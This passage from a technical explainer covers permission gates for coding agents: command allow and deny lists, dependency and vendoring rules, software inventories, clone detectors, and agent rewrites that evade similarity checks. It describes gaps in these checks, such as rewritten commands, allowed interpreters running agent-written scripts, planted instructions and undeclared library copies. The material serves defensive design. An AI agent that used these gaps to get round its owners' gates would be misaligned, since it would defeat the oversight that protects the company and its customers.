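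| `pytest && curl https://example.com/rates.csv` | `pytest`, and a `curl` command that matches the deny rule | Refused |
| `pytest &&` | An incomplete command that Claude Code cannot split, so the allow rule does not apply | The user decides |

A command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but one part that matches a deny rule blocks the whole command, even if that part is nested inside a loop. The refused command would only have fetched a table of exchange rates. The owners accepted false refusals like this one when they banned `curl`. The incomplete command is probably a slip, and the prompt takes the user a few seconds.

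Claude Code also treats allow and deny rules differently when a command starts by setting a variable, which can change how the program behaves. A deny rule matches the command no matter which variable it sets, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a built-in list of harmless ones.

Codex splits fewer commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which calls the feature experimental, Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. It treats a script with variables, wildcards or loops as a single unit, so a rule that allows `git add` does not allow such a script just because it contains that command. This leads to more prompts, but Codex does not have to interpret complicated scripts. The rules control only which commands may run outside Codex's sandbox, so a command that no rule allows can still run inside it.

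### A form of words and a program

A deny rule on `curl *` matches text, so it covers only the forms its author anticipated and those that the harness converts to them. The same command can be written in other ways, because one program can have several names on the same machine and most programs accept their options in more than one order. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes the command and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

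Someone writing a rule about a command's arguments has to anticipate even more. Anthropic calls such rules "fragile" and gives the example of an allow rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub addresses. The writer has to predict where the address will appear in the command and how the agent will write it. A wrong prediction in an allow list usually leads only to an extra prompt, but in a deny list it lets the command through.

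A rule can check an address more reliably if the address has its own field. Rules for Claude Code's built-in web-fetching tool compare the host name in the request with a list of domains. Anthropic suggests denying download commands and allowing this tool for approved sites. It adds that other commands can still reach the network, so owners who need a firm restriction should also use the sandbox.

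Other vendors describe their command rules in similar terms. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, in the Visual Studio Code documentation, calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Microsoft says its parser may miss some commands in a line and uses the Bash grammar to read commands for two other shells, and that its detection of file writes is limited. Cursor's *LLM safety and controls* warns that a determined agent, or instructions planted in what it reads, might get past the editor's allow list.

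Vendors have a commercial reason to make their protections sound strong, so these admissions are good evidence that the gaps exist. None of the vendors gives a rate for how often agents run into the gaps.

### Programs that run other programs

Many development commands start a program that runs another program. The `python` interpreter runs whatever file the command names. A task runner such as `make` runs the commands listed under a named task in one of the project's files. If the owners allow `python *`, they approve every Python program on the machine, including any that the agent has just written.

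The nightly report shows what this means for the payments company. In March, after adding the consultant to the recipients, an agent runs the report to check that it works:

```sh
python nightly_report.py
```

The consultant receives a table of totals, which is harmless. In April another agent adds customers' names and runs the same command to check that the columns line up, which sends the names outside the company. The command contains no download tool, and `python *` allows it both times.

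The command's text was identical in the March and April runs, so a rule that checks only the text could not have accepted the first and refused the second. A better parser would not help, because the difference is in a file that the rule doesn't check.

Claude Code limits the risk from such programs but does not remove it. It does not treat runners such as `npx` and `docker exec` as wrappers, so an allow rule for a command does not cover the same command inside a runner. But a rule that allows a runner followed by `*` matches any command passed to that runner. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate rule for each combination, such as `devbox run npm test`. Claude Code is stricter with `find`, a search program that can also delete files or run commands on what it finds. No rule ending in `*` can approve those uses in advance.

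The narrower rules still approve commands by name. `npm test` runs whatever test command the project's settings define, and an agent may be able to edit those settings. Cursor's examples of commands for an allow list, `npm install`, `pip install`, `cargo build` and `make test`, can all run code supplied by the project or by outside packages. These are sensible examples because an agent that can't install, build or test is of little use, but allowing them means trusting code that the rule never checks.

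A gate could read the script that a command runs before deciding whether to allow the command. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a classifier that can do this. The classifier might detect the names and the outside recipient in April, but it would be judging what the code does, and such judgements are sometimes wrong.

### Allow lists and deny lists

Command rules differ most in whether they allow a command that nobody anticipated. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Gemini CLI, gives an example configuration of each kind. One allows only `git` and `npm`. The other blocks `rm`, which deletes files, and allows everything else.

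| Command | Only `git` and `npm` allowed | Only `rm` blocked |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Accepted | Accepted |
| `rm -rf /` | Refused | Refused |
| `ls -l`, which lists files | Refused | Accepted |
| A command the owner did not foresee | Refused | Accepted |

The allow list produces a false refusal when the unforeseen command is harmless, as `ls -l` is, and the deny list produces a false acceptance when the command is harmful. Owners usually hear about false refusals quickly, because someone's work stops, and can add the missing command, but they may learn about a false acceptance only from the damage it causes.

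Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* calls an allow list the most secure approach. Google has deprecated the older setting for blocked commands in favour of a more general policy engine, which still supports deny rules. A copy of the guide hosted by Mintlify explains that blocking depends on knowing the bad commands in advance, and that users may find ways around simple text matches.

An allow list restricts an agent only if the gate refuses or questions everything else. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes a mode called `dontAsk` that denies anything the list doesn't allow. In another mode, `bypassPermissions`, an agent whose list contains only the file-reading tool can still use every other tool that no rule denies. Google's *Policy engine* says that Gemini CLI asks the user about shell commands by default and refuses them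 if no user is present.

Even a strict allow list can let harmful commands through. Google's example blocks listing the files in a folder but allows `npm install`, which can run code from outside packages. To prevent this, the list's owners would have to include only commands that are harmless with every argument and every file they might read. Listing files or printing the date would meet that standard more easily than building or testing software.

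Allow lists also tend to grow during ordinary work. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves a rule for future sessions in that repository. It offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Codex sometimes suggests a rule, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. A user tired of prompts may skip that review, and a broad rule such as `python *` ends many prompts at once.

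Owners can combine both kinds of list, for example by denying a few commands that no task needs, allowing routine ones, and having the gate prompt a person about the rest. The allow list still determines what happens to unforeseen commands if that person reads the prompts before answering.

### How the rules grow

Vendors keep adding to the forms that their gates recognise. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code began checking the files that a command takes its input from. Version 2.1.269 added a check on the files written by `tee`, a program that saves a copy of its input. Version 2.1.290 extended a check on `ps`, which lists running programs, because one of its options also prints their environment variables, which can contain passwords.

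In May 2026, Anthropic's sample settings included an allow rule for `git * main`. The `*` matches any text, including the subcommand (such as `push`), so the rule approved any `git` command that ended in `main`. By November, Anthropic was advising owners to put the `*` after the subcommand, and Claude Code displayed a warning at startup about rules like the one in the old sample.

Such additions reduce both kinds of error. Checking the files that `tee` writes closes a gap in the file rules. Stripping `timeout` prevents a needless prompt for a test command that the owner has already allowed. Vendors presumably first add the forms that agents and users produce often, so even a short addition may prevent many errors.

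But vendors cannot finish the list for a general-purpose shell, because developers install new programs with their own options and new versions of existing programs add more. Someone writing a rule for `ps` has to know that one letter among its arguments exposes environment variables, and they need similar knowledge of every other program on the machine.

Knowing every installed program would not be enough either. A shell script can use variables, conditions and loops, and it can compute the name of the next program while it runs. Whether a script will ever start `curl` therefore depends on its behaviour, and by the action version of Rice's theorem, no checker can decide this for every script.

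A gate can avoid this problem by restricting the language, as a settings file does for the company's reports. If the owners accept only complete commands from a fixed list, with no variables or wildcards, the gate can determine without error whether a command is on the list. The owners would still have to examine what each listed command runs, and agents would lose the shell features that make many tasks quick.

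An update to the harness can also change what an existing rule matches, which makes verdicts less predictable. Codex partly addresses this by letting an owner list, beside each rule, commands that should match and commands that should not. Codex checks these examples whenever it loads the rules, so it would catch a changed verdict, but only on the forms of command the owner included.

### What command rules are good for

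When an agent makes a mistake, it usually does so with a command written in its ordinary form. It might delete the wrong folder with `rm` or publish unfinished work with `git push`, and a rule that matches that form will stop it. The rule can also help the agent correct its mistake, because Codex and Gemini CLI let owners attach an explanation to a refusal. OpenAI recommends naming an acceptable alternative in that explanation.

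OpenAI uses such rules for its own engineers, according to its *Running Codex safely*. Common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, while particular dangerous ones require approval or are blocked. This reduces approval prompts for routine work, so people can focus on the commands that OpenAI considers risky.

A rule that requires approval can be more useful than one that blocks a command when the right answer depends on the situation. The payments company might want agents to push finished work except on the day of a release. Claude Code asks about a command that matches an ask rule even in auto mode, so a person who knows the release schedule can decide. But for `python nightly_report.py`, the prompt would show the same text in March and April, and the person would need to know what had changed in the file to decide.

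Owners should check whether their tool blocks a command or only requires approval. In Visual Studio Code, setting a command to `false` requires approval for it but does not ban it. Microsoft says that in Copilot agent sessions, the software can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks these rules.

Command records are useful after something has gone wrong. According to Google, administrators can set Gemini CLI to send data on tool use to a central server, with or without the text of users' prompts. If customers' names reached the consultant, a log of commands would show when an agent ran the report, and the repository's history would show which version of the code was current at the time. The company could then work out whose names it had sent and tell those customers.

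## Dependency rules and vendored code

The payments company's fourth hard rule blocks any package that isn't on an approved list. The gate recognises a package by its name in the manifest or lockfile, so it can miss a package whose code is in the repository but whose name is in neither file.

### What dependency rules compare

The manifest lists only the packages that the project's developers chose. Those packages often need others, which the lockfile includes as well. In a Python project, two lines of a manifest might look like this:

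```text
requests==2.32.3
sheetwriter>=1.4
```

The first line requires an exact version of `requests`, a real package for sending web requests. The second accepts version 1.4 or later of `sheetwriter`, a library invented for this example that saves reports as spreadsheets.

A dependency rule looks up these entries in another list. The payments gate compares names with the approved list. A vulnerability check also needs the version, because its database lists known flaws by the versions they affect. A licence check looks up the terms under which others may use each package.

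GitHub's *Dependency review* describes a service that checks vulnerabilities and licences. When someone opens a pull request, the service compares the project's dependencies before and after the change, including indirect ones in the lockfile. By default, its automated check fails if the change introduces a version with a known vulnerability. Owners can set a minimum severity and list the licences they allow or deny. A failed check blocks the change only if the owners require it to pass.

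GitHub's dependency check examines only the packages that a change adds or updates, so GitHub has separate alerts for flaws in packages that a project already uses. According to an older GitHub guide, the check also lets a package through when it cannot detect the licence, although it reports the package. Owners who want a hard licence rule would need the check to fail in that case.

Some projects determine their dependencies only during the build. They can upload the resulting list to GitHub, which includes it in the comparison. If the review runs before the upload finishes, it may lack some of the data, so GitHub recommends running both steps in one workflow.

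Import rules check the import statements in source code, which are lines that load code from another file or package. ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, has a rule called `no-restricted-imports` that compares the name in each import statement with a list of banned names and patterns. A company can use such a rule to allow a package in one part of a project and ban it in another. The ESLint rule does not check modules that a program loads through a function call while it runs.

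### Why projects store outside code

Vendoring means storing a copy of an outside package inside the project's own repository. According to Go's module reference, it ensures that all the files used in a build are in one place. Go's build commands then load packages from the `vendor` folder without using the network. The payments company could therefore build its service on a machine with no internet connection, or rebuild last year's release after a package has disappeared from the public registry.

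Other developers vendor a package because they need to repair it before its authors do. Such repairs conflict with the aim of keeping an exact copy. Go's documentation tells developers not to change vendored packages, and Rust's *Source Replacement* directs anyone patching one to a separate mechanism.

### The records that Go and Rust keep

In Go, `go mod vendor` copies the packages that a project needs into the `vendor` folder and lists their versions in a file named `modules.txt`. During a build, Go compares this list with the project's manifest, `go.mod`, and stops if the versions disagree. A test in Go's source code shows a stricter check for projects that declare Go 1.23 or later. If the code needs a package that is in the folder but missing from the list, Go ignores the copy and the build fails.

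Both checks cover only the list of packages. Go does not check whether anyone has edited a vendored file. A developer can find out by running `go mod vendor` again, which deletes and recreates the `vendor` folder, and seeing whether anything has changed. `go mod verify` compares file contents with a stored checksum, but only for the downloaded packages on the developer's machine, not the copies in `vendor`.

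Rust's package manager, Cargo, records a checksum for every file of a vendored package. It recomputes each recorded checksum and stops the build if one differs, so it would reject an edited line that Go would build. If the record for a single package is missing, Cargo does not load any package from the folder that contains the package.

Rust's documentation describes the checksums as protection against "accidental modifications". They are stored beside the code, so a match shows that the two agree, but not that either matches what the package's authors published.

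The check also rejects harmless changes. *Cargo vendoring with cdylib builds*, a thread on Rust's user forum, describes how this happened with the package `hashbrown`. The package's record included a lockfile, but its list of files for Git to ignore included the lockfile too. When a developer saved the vendored copy in a repository, Git left the lockfile out and Cargo's check failed, although according to the thread the build never uses that file.

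### One library stored in three ways

The finance staff at the payments company want the nightly report as a spreadsheet. An agent finds that `sheetwriter` can produce one, but the company has not approved the library. Whenever the library fails to format a cell, it sends its developers an error report containing the whole row. The nightly report includes customers' names, so a formatting error would send customer records outside the company.

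If the agent declared the library in the manifest, the gate would reject the change. The gate would also reject it if the agent kept the manifest entry and stored a copy under `vendor/` because the company's build machine is offline. But if a developer asks the agent to add only the library's folder to the repository, the manifest does not change, so the approved-list rule has nothing to check. The table adds three other kinds of rule that the company might use.

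| Rule | Declared in the manifest | Vendored and declared | Vendored but not declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of packages | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Vulnerability and licence checks | Look up the name and version | Look up the name and version | Find no entry to look up |
| Ban on importing `sheetwriter` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if the copy keeps its name |
| Ban on edits under `vendor/` | Does not apply | Refuses | Refuses if the copy is in that folder |

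The library sends the same error report in all three cases. Declaring it does not make it safer, but it gives people a name to investigate. The import ban and the path rule can catch an undeclared copy only while it keeps its usual name or location. If the code is in an ordinary source file beside the report's own functions, neither rule matches it.

In a recent Go project, the build would reject the undeclared copy in `vendor` because the package would be missing from `modules.txt`. Adding it there would not be enough, since that list must agree with the manifest, which the approved-list rule checks. Go thus ties outside packages in `vendor` to names that a gate can check, but code in the project's own folders needs no such entry.

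A reviewer also gets less help when a library is committed as a plain file. GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* notes that its detailed comparison of dependencies is not available for committed JavaScript files such as `jquery.js`, the single file in which many websites store the jQuery library. The reviewer can still read the file, but has to work out the library's version and look up its known flaws separately.

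### What software inventories miss

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the outside components in a piece of software. Companies use SBOMs to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. If the tools that create SBOMs could recognise undeclared copies, a gate could compare the SBOM with the approved list instead of relying on the manifest.

In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) tested five widely used inventory tools on small projects built around their own packages, so they knew exactly what each inventory should contain. They wrote 45 tests in six programming languages. Most tools found the packages installed by a package manager, although they often listed other things too. No tool found a package whose source file the researchers had copied into the project.

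In Go and PHP, the researchers also placed a package in the vendor folder without adding it to any manifest. All five tools passed this test for Go but not for PHP. Reichmann and colleagues attribute the Go results to the language's heavy reliance on `go.mod`, and concede that the Go test arguably does not test undeclared code.

The researchers then read the tools' source code to explain these results. The tools mostly read manifests and lockfiles or query package managers. Only one, cdxgen, can search a project's source code for dependencies, and only if the user selects an option. Since the study used default settings, its results are a minimum for what the tools can detect. They show which kinds of copy the tools miss, but not how many real projects contain them.

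Most of the five tools produce an empty inventory when they find no components, which an inattentive user could take to mean that the project has none. ORT instead stops with an error when a file it expects is missing. A gate should do the same, since an empty inventory would pass a check against any list of approved components.

The tools often disagree on real projects. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) evaluated 55,444 inventories that six tools had generated from 3,287 repositories. Agreement between tools about which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. The tools' licence information was less than 20% accurate. A year later, the tools also showed low consistency with their earlier versions.

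These figures don't measure how much bundled code the tools miss, because their results can differ for other reasons. For example, Reichmann and colleagues found that only four of their five tools listed the Rust language itself as a component. Still, an approved-list rule that relied on an inventory would give different results depending on the tool, and its results might change after an update. It would lose the predictability that makes a syntactic rule suitable as a hard constraint.

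Even a declared package may lack the exact version number that a rule needs. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the inventories that GitHub generates, found that missing or inexact versions force vulnerability checkers either to report too many flaws or to ignore the component. Reichmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 46% of Python's `requirements.txt` manifests give explicit version numbers.

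### How Linux distributions handle bundled copies

A Linux distribution combines an operating system with thousands of programs from different authors. If many of them share one copy of a library, the distribution's maintainers can fix a flaw for all of them at once, but they first have to find every copy if each program bundles its own. Fedora's *Why Bundled Libraries are a problem* adds that bundled code makes licence audits larger.

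Debian's *Source packages*, a chapter of its policy manual, says that packages should not use vendored copies of a library unless the library's authors intended it to be included that way. If Debian already has the library, the program should use Debian's version. If not, someone should package the library separately where possible. Debian (2026) kept this rule in the manual's March edition.

Fedora allows more copies. Under Fedora's *Bundled software policy*, a program must use the system's libraries if its authors support that. If they do not, the packager must publicly ask them about supporting it, and may meanwhile include the copy if the package declares it in a line of this form:

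```text
Provides: bundled(<libname>) = <version>
```

LWN, a Linux news site, reported the text of this policy when Fedora's engineering committee approved it in October 2015. The declaration lets Fedora's maintainers search for a library by name when someone finds a flaw in it, even though its code is inside another package.

The payments company could adopt the same system by requiring an entry in a central file for every library that someone copies into the repository. Its gate could then compare those entries with the approved list. This would help with the developer's request for a copy of `sheetwriter`, provided the agent followed the instruction to declare it. If the agent left out the entry, the gate would handle the change as if it contained no outside code.

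Distributions therefore also search for undeclared copies. Debian's *Embedded code copies* describes a list of packages that contain other projects' code, kept in the security team's repository. The list includes unused copies and records modified versions, so the team can check whether they share a flaw. Debian also has several tools for detecting copies, including one that finds duplicate files. Fedora has tried to generate such a list automatically, but its *Packages that embed code copies* warns of many false positives and false negatives and says someone must verify each entry by hand.

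### Checks for undeclared code

The simplest addition to the payments gate would be a rule on the `vendor` folder. The company could let agents propose changes there and check that the folder matches the declared packages, since a ban would prevent legitimate updates. The Moby project, the open-source basis of the container software Docker, has a script that does this, and Fuchsia, a Google operating system, keeps a copy of it. The script recreates the folder and fails if any file differs from the submitted version or an extra file appears. It also warns when a vendored package has no licence file.

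This check would detect an edited line in a vendored package, which Go's ordinary build does not. It needs a fresh copy of the packages each time, which usually requires a network connection, and it rejects every local patch. It also covers only the vendor folder, so the company would need another check for outside code stored elsewhere.

A gate could compute a hash of each new file, a checksum practically unique to the file's contents, and look it up in an index of published packages. A match would identify `sheetwriter` wherever its files were, and the gate could then check the package against the approved list and look up its known flaws. Debian offers a public search of its own source code by file hash, but the company would need to build an index of the packages its developers are likely to use and keep it up to date.

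Exact matching rarely mistakes original code for a copy, except with very short files. For example, thousands of Python packages contain an empty `__init__.py` file, so the gate should ignore such matches. The main weakness is that any change to a file, even converting its line endings from Windows to Linux format, produces a different hash and prevents a match. Finding altered copies or rewritten code requires other methods.

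Without an index, the gate could still refuse any change that adds more than, say, 1,000 lines of code, since a copied library is often much longer than an ordinary edit. But some libraries have only a few dozen lines, and agents can legitimately write long features, tests and generated files. Splitting a large feature into smaller changes also makes it harder to review as a whole. A size limit would work better as a reason to ask a person than as a hard rule.

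The company could also require approval for any change that contains someone else's copyright notice or licence text. These are easy to search for, but people who copy code sometimes leave them out. Reviewing the code can also be slow. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague would need 25 hours to read a library of 10,000 lines. It would usually be quicker to find out which published package the files came from, compare their hashes, and then decide whether to approve that package. The colleague would still have to find the error reports in `sheetwriter`, because matching hashes show only that the copy is genuine.

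### How coding agents add packages

Agents do not seem to add packages often. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents in popular GitHub projects. The agents imported outside libraries in 21.8% of the pull requests but added a new package to a manifest in only 1.3%, so most imports presumably used packages the projects already had. The new packages were mainly for testing and development, and 75% had a stated version.

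The 1.3% may be too low. Of 7,480 pull requests in TypeScript and JavaScript, 2,847 imported outside libraries, but only 9 added a package. The researchers used text patterns to search partial records of each change, and they acknowledge that this can miss cases. The rate also varied by language, reaching 6.1% in C#.

Twist and Zhang suggest that the rate may be low because agents have trouble installing packages and resolving conflicts between them. It may also be low because agents write the functions they need themselves or copy them from a library. The study did not look for copied code or measure whether any agent intended to avoid a dependency rule, so it provides no evidence that agents copy code for that purpose.

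When agents do declare packages, they sometimes choose unsafe versions. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. In 2.46% of cases, agents chose a version with a vulnerability already known at the time of the pull request. A check like GitHub's is well suited to catching this mistake, because the package and its version are in the manifest and the flaw is already public.

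## Copied and rewritten code

A dependency rule matches a package's declared name, and a file hash matches only an exact copy. But developers and agents also copy single functions from a library, sometimes altering them, or write new code that does the same job. Plagiarism and duplicate-code detectors can trace some of this code, and the owners of the payments repository could add one to their gate.

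### Four types of clone

A clone is a piece of code that is identical or similar to another piece. Researchers usually distinguish four types. Suppose the spreadsheet library `sheetwriter` contains this function, which finds the length of the longest entry in a column so that the library can set the column's width:

```python
def widest(rows, column):
    width = 0
    for row in rows:
        if len(row[column]) > width:
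            width = len(row[column])
    return width
```

A Type 1 clone has the same text apart from layout and comments. An agent would create one by pasting these six lines into the nightly report's code and adding a comment above them. In a Type 2 clone, the names differ as well:

```python
def max_length(table, field):
    longest = 0
    for record in table:
        if len(record[field]) > longest:
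            longest = len(record[field])
    return longest
```

A Type 3 clone has statements added, changed or removed. This one stores each length before comparing it:

```python
def max_length(table, field):
    longest = 0
    for record in table:
        size = len(record[field])
        if size > longest:
            longest = size
    return longest
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with a different structure:

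```python
def max_length(table, field):
    return max((len(record[field]) for record in table), default=0)
```

All these versions return the same number for any table of text. None of them adds a name to the manifest, so they all pass the approved-list rule.

### What detectors compare

A file hash finds a Type 1 clone only when the whole file is identical, so it misses a function pasted into a longer file.

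Token-based detectors ignore layout, comments and names. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of tokens, labels for elements such as an assignment or the start of a loop. It then finds runs of tokens that both programs contain and reports the share of tokens in those runs. MOSS hashes short overlapping sequences, keeps some of the hashes as fingerprints and compares the two programs' fingerprints. The original `widest` and its Type 2 clone produce the same tokens. The extra line in the Type 3 clone breaks one long match into shorter ones. For Python, JPlag by default counts only runs of at least 12 tokens, so it can overlook short fragments.

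Other detectors compare syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest. In `widest`, an assignment is inside a condition, which is inside a loop. Renaming the variables does not change this nesting, and the extra line in the Type 3 clone changes only part of it. The one-line version has neither the loop statement nor the condition, so its tree is quite different.

A learned embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of code. Training can give the loop and the one-line version similar lists even though they share little text. However, a rule based on embeddings would be less predictable than a rule about file paths.

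All of these methods except the file hash produce a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off. CENTRIS, for example, looks for open-source libraries inside other projects by comparing functions. According to *JC-Finder* (2025), which presents a rival tool, CENTRIS reports a library only if enough of the library's functions match, and Java developers often copy fewer than that. A lower cut-off would catch more of these cases but also flag more code that merely resembles the library.

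### Why no detector can find every rewrite

A perfect detector of Type 4 clones would have to determine whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. This is undecidable. Take any program *M* and any input *w*, and compare these two functions:

```python
def a(n):
    simulate(M, w)
    return 0

def b(n):
    return 0
```

The function `b` always returns 0. The function `a` always returns 0 if *M* halts on *w*, and never returns otherwise. The two compute the same function if and only if *M* halts on *w*, so a detector that was always right about such pairs would solve the halting problem.

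Letting the detector run forever on difficult pairs doesn't help either. A procedure that eventually confirmed every difference would confirm that `a` and `b` differ whenever *M* never halts, and no procedure can confirm every case of non-halting. Eventually confirming every match is also impossible. A function `c` can run *M* on *w* for `n` steps and return 1 if *M* has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This function matches `b` on every whole number `n` exactly when *M* never halts, so a procedure that eventually confirmed every match would also confirm every case of non-halting.

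Detectors can still be right about particular pairs. A person or a program can prove that the one-line version of `widest` matches the original. If a function accepts only a few inputs and always finishes, a detector can try them all. Running both versions on sample tables will also reveal many differences. But no detector that always finishes can find every Type 4 clone without flagging anything else.

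Even with a perfect test of equivalence, the payments company could not tell whether code that does the same job as the library was copied from it. Many programmers asked to write code that finds the longest entry in a column would write one of the versions above without having seen `sheetwriter`.

### How much code projects copy

Exact copying is the easiest kind to measure, because researchers can compare hashes across millions of repositories. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) used World of Code, a research collection that covers nearly all public open-source code, to find the first repository in which each version of a file appeared and every later repository that contained it. Of about 16 billion file versions, 6.9% appeared in more than one project. About 80% of the 108 million projects contained at least one file that had appeared earlier in another project.

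These figures leave out altered copies and functions pasted into another file, so the researchers treat them as a lower bound on copying. But two projects can also have files with the same hash without deliberate copying, because both used the same generator or kept the same default settings. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 copying events in World of Code and classified 28.9% as coincidental or generated. A language model classified the events and agreed with human coders 82% of the time on a test sample.

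Copied files rarely come with a record of their source. A study by He and colleagues found a usable pointer to the source in 4.25% of copying events, and in 10.5% of those in which a project stored an outside library. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the search covered only part of each file, along with commit messages and linked discussions. To check an undeclared library against the approved list, an owner would therefore usually have to identify it from the code itself.

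Missing records delay security repairs. In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022) used file hashes to look for orphan vulnerabilities, which are flaws that survive in copies after the original project has fixed them. A later search of the same kind started from 3,615 vulnerable files and found more than three million such copies in over 700,000 projects. A flaw in the compression library zlib remained in an undeclared copy inside PointCloudLibrary for nearly nine years, according to He and colleagues.

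He and colleagues also traced 17,314 commits that copied a version of a file later found to have a security flaw. In 88% of these commits, the project was storing an outside library. Where the researchers could see both the original fix and a later change to the copy, the median delay was 640 days.

Estimates of how many copies are ever repaired vary widely. The estimate from the search that found three million copies is 1.3%. For stored libraries, He and colleagues estimate 44% if a repair must match the official fix exactly, and 83% if any later edit to the flawed file counts. Owners therefore should not assume that someone will repair a copy, or that nobody will.

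Finding altered copies requires tools that compare smaller pieces of code. CENTRIS looks for whole libraries in this way. *Movery* (Woo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that looks for vulnerable code in modified open-source components. Such a tool could help the payments company find a flawed function that an agent had pasted and edited.

Most of this copying probably has nothing to do with avoiding a rule. Among commits that stored an outside library and explained why, He and colleagues found that about 70% did so because the original project was broken, slow to respond or missing a repair, while only 11% did so to make the files available offline. JavaScript's history also suggests copying depends on how easy the alternative is. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that the share of JavaScript files that other projects copied fell more steeply from about 2010, when the package manager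 npm appeared, though they say they did not test whether npm was the cause. If a convenient package manager reduces copying, an approval process that takes weeks may increase it.

### What coding agents change

Rewriting a library used to be much slower than copying it. In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, Willison (2026) recalls how Compaq in 1982 cloned the IBM BIOS, the program that starts a computer. One team studied the original and wrote a specification, and another team built a new version from the specification alone. Such work took teams weeks or months, but Willison says coding agents can do a version of it in hours.

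Rewriting a library took so much work that its absence from the manifest was a fair sign that the repository lacked its features. Few developers would have spent weeks reproducing a spreadsheet library when they could ask a colleague to approve it. A developer who pasted in the library instead left text that a hash or a token detector might find. When an agent can write a replacement in an afternoon, the manifest is a less reliable guide to what the repository can do, and the replacement may share little text with the library.

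Moumoula and colleagues had coding agents rewrite six open-source Python projects of roughly 900 to 10,000 lines, and measured how long the rewrites took and how similar they were to the originals. The agents had access to the original code throughout. On one project, five agents produced 15 rewrites, and all 15 passed a fixed set of behavioural tests after the agents repaired them. The median time was 18 minutes for the initial rewrite and 15 minutes for the repair. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the originals' code, so passing them does not show that a rewrite reproduced everything the original does.

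In a larger set of 54 rewrites that were supposed to have a new architecture, 46 passed the tests. JPlag gave 42 of the 54 a similarity below 25%, and the median was 12.6%. For comparison, rewrites of different projects had similarities of up to 10.5% with each other. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored 10.5% or lower against their originals, so JPlag could not distinguish them from unrelated code.

The score also varied between runs. Three runs of the same agent on the same project, with the same instructions, produced similarities of 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. In 7 of 18 combinations of agent and project, repeated runs fell on both sides of the 25% line. A similarity rule in the payments gate could therefore refuse one rewrite and accept another that the same agent produced from the same instructions.

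Detectors based on embeddings did somewhat better, though not well enough to serve as a gate. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 282 real repositories and rewrites that had passed behavioural tests, some in the original programming language and others in a different one. The benchmark also includes independent projects with similar purposes, so a detector has to do more than recognise that two programs are both spreadsheets.

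The best detector that could process the whole benchmark was UniXcoder, a neural network that produces embeddings. When given a random related pair and a random unrelated pair, it scored the related pair higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the true source first among 20 candidates for 22% of the rewrites. But in just 1% of cases, the source both ranked first and was more similar to the rewrite than to any of the independent projects. When Hu and colleagues used that stricter standard to judge pairs, UniXcoder recognised 2.3% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the others. A gate with this cut-off would miss almost every rewrite, though it would raise few false alarms.

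Translation between languages explains only part of the difficulty. Even when both versions were in Java, UniXcoder recognised only 9% of related pairs under the stricter standard, though it ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 83% of the time. Hu and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested fall well short, not that detection is impossible.

Results are better for single files. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) had three language models paraphrase 352 Java files, then compared the instructions in the compiled programs instead of the source text. Comparing pairs of neighbouring instructions worked best, with an average score of 0.83, where 1 means the detector recognised every paraphrase and cleared every unrelated file. The task was easier than the one in *Launder-Bench*, because the unrelated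 files came from projects with no particular connection to the originals. Fedorov and colleagues also chose the best cut-off on the same files used to report the results, which makes the score look better than it would on new files. Still, the study suggests that a detector may recognise a light paraphrase even when it would miss a redesigned library.

A detector that looks for shared details can also mistake independent work for copying, because programs for the same task have many details in common. Moumoula and colleagues checked which outside packages, names and constants from each original also appeared in its rewrites. The rewrites kept 54% of the original's outside packages, against about 10% in unrelated projects. But when one of the researchers wrote an independent program for each task, those programs also contained 54% of the original's packages. The comparison is rough, with only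 one independent program per project, but it shows why a gate that looked for traces of `sheetwriter` might refuse spreadsheet code that an agent had written from scratch.

### The chardet dispute

In March 2026, a similarity score was used as evidence in a public argument about a new version of chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it for over a decade. Earlier versions used the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Blanchard produced version 7.0.0 with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and described it as a complete rewrite. He released it under the MIT licence, which has far fewer conditions.

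Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. In his statement, which Willison quotes, he argued that calling the release a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original code, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

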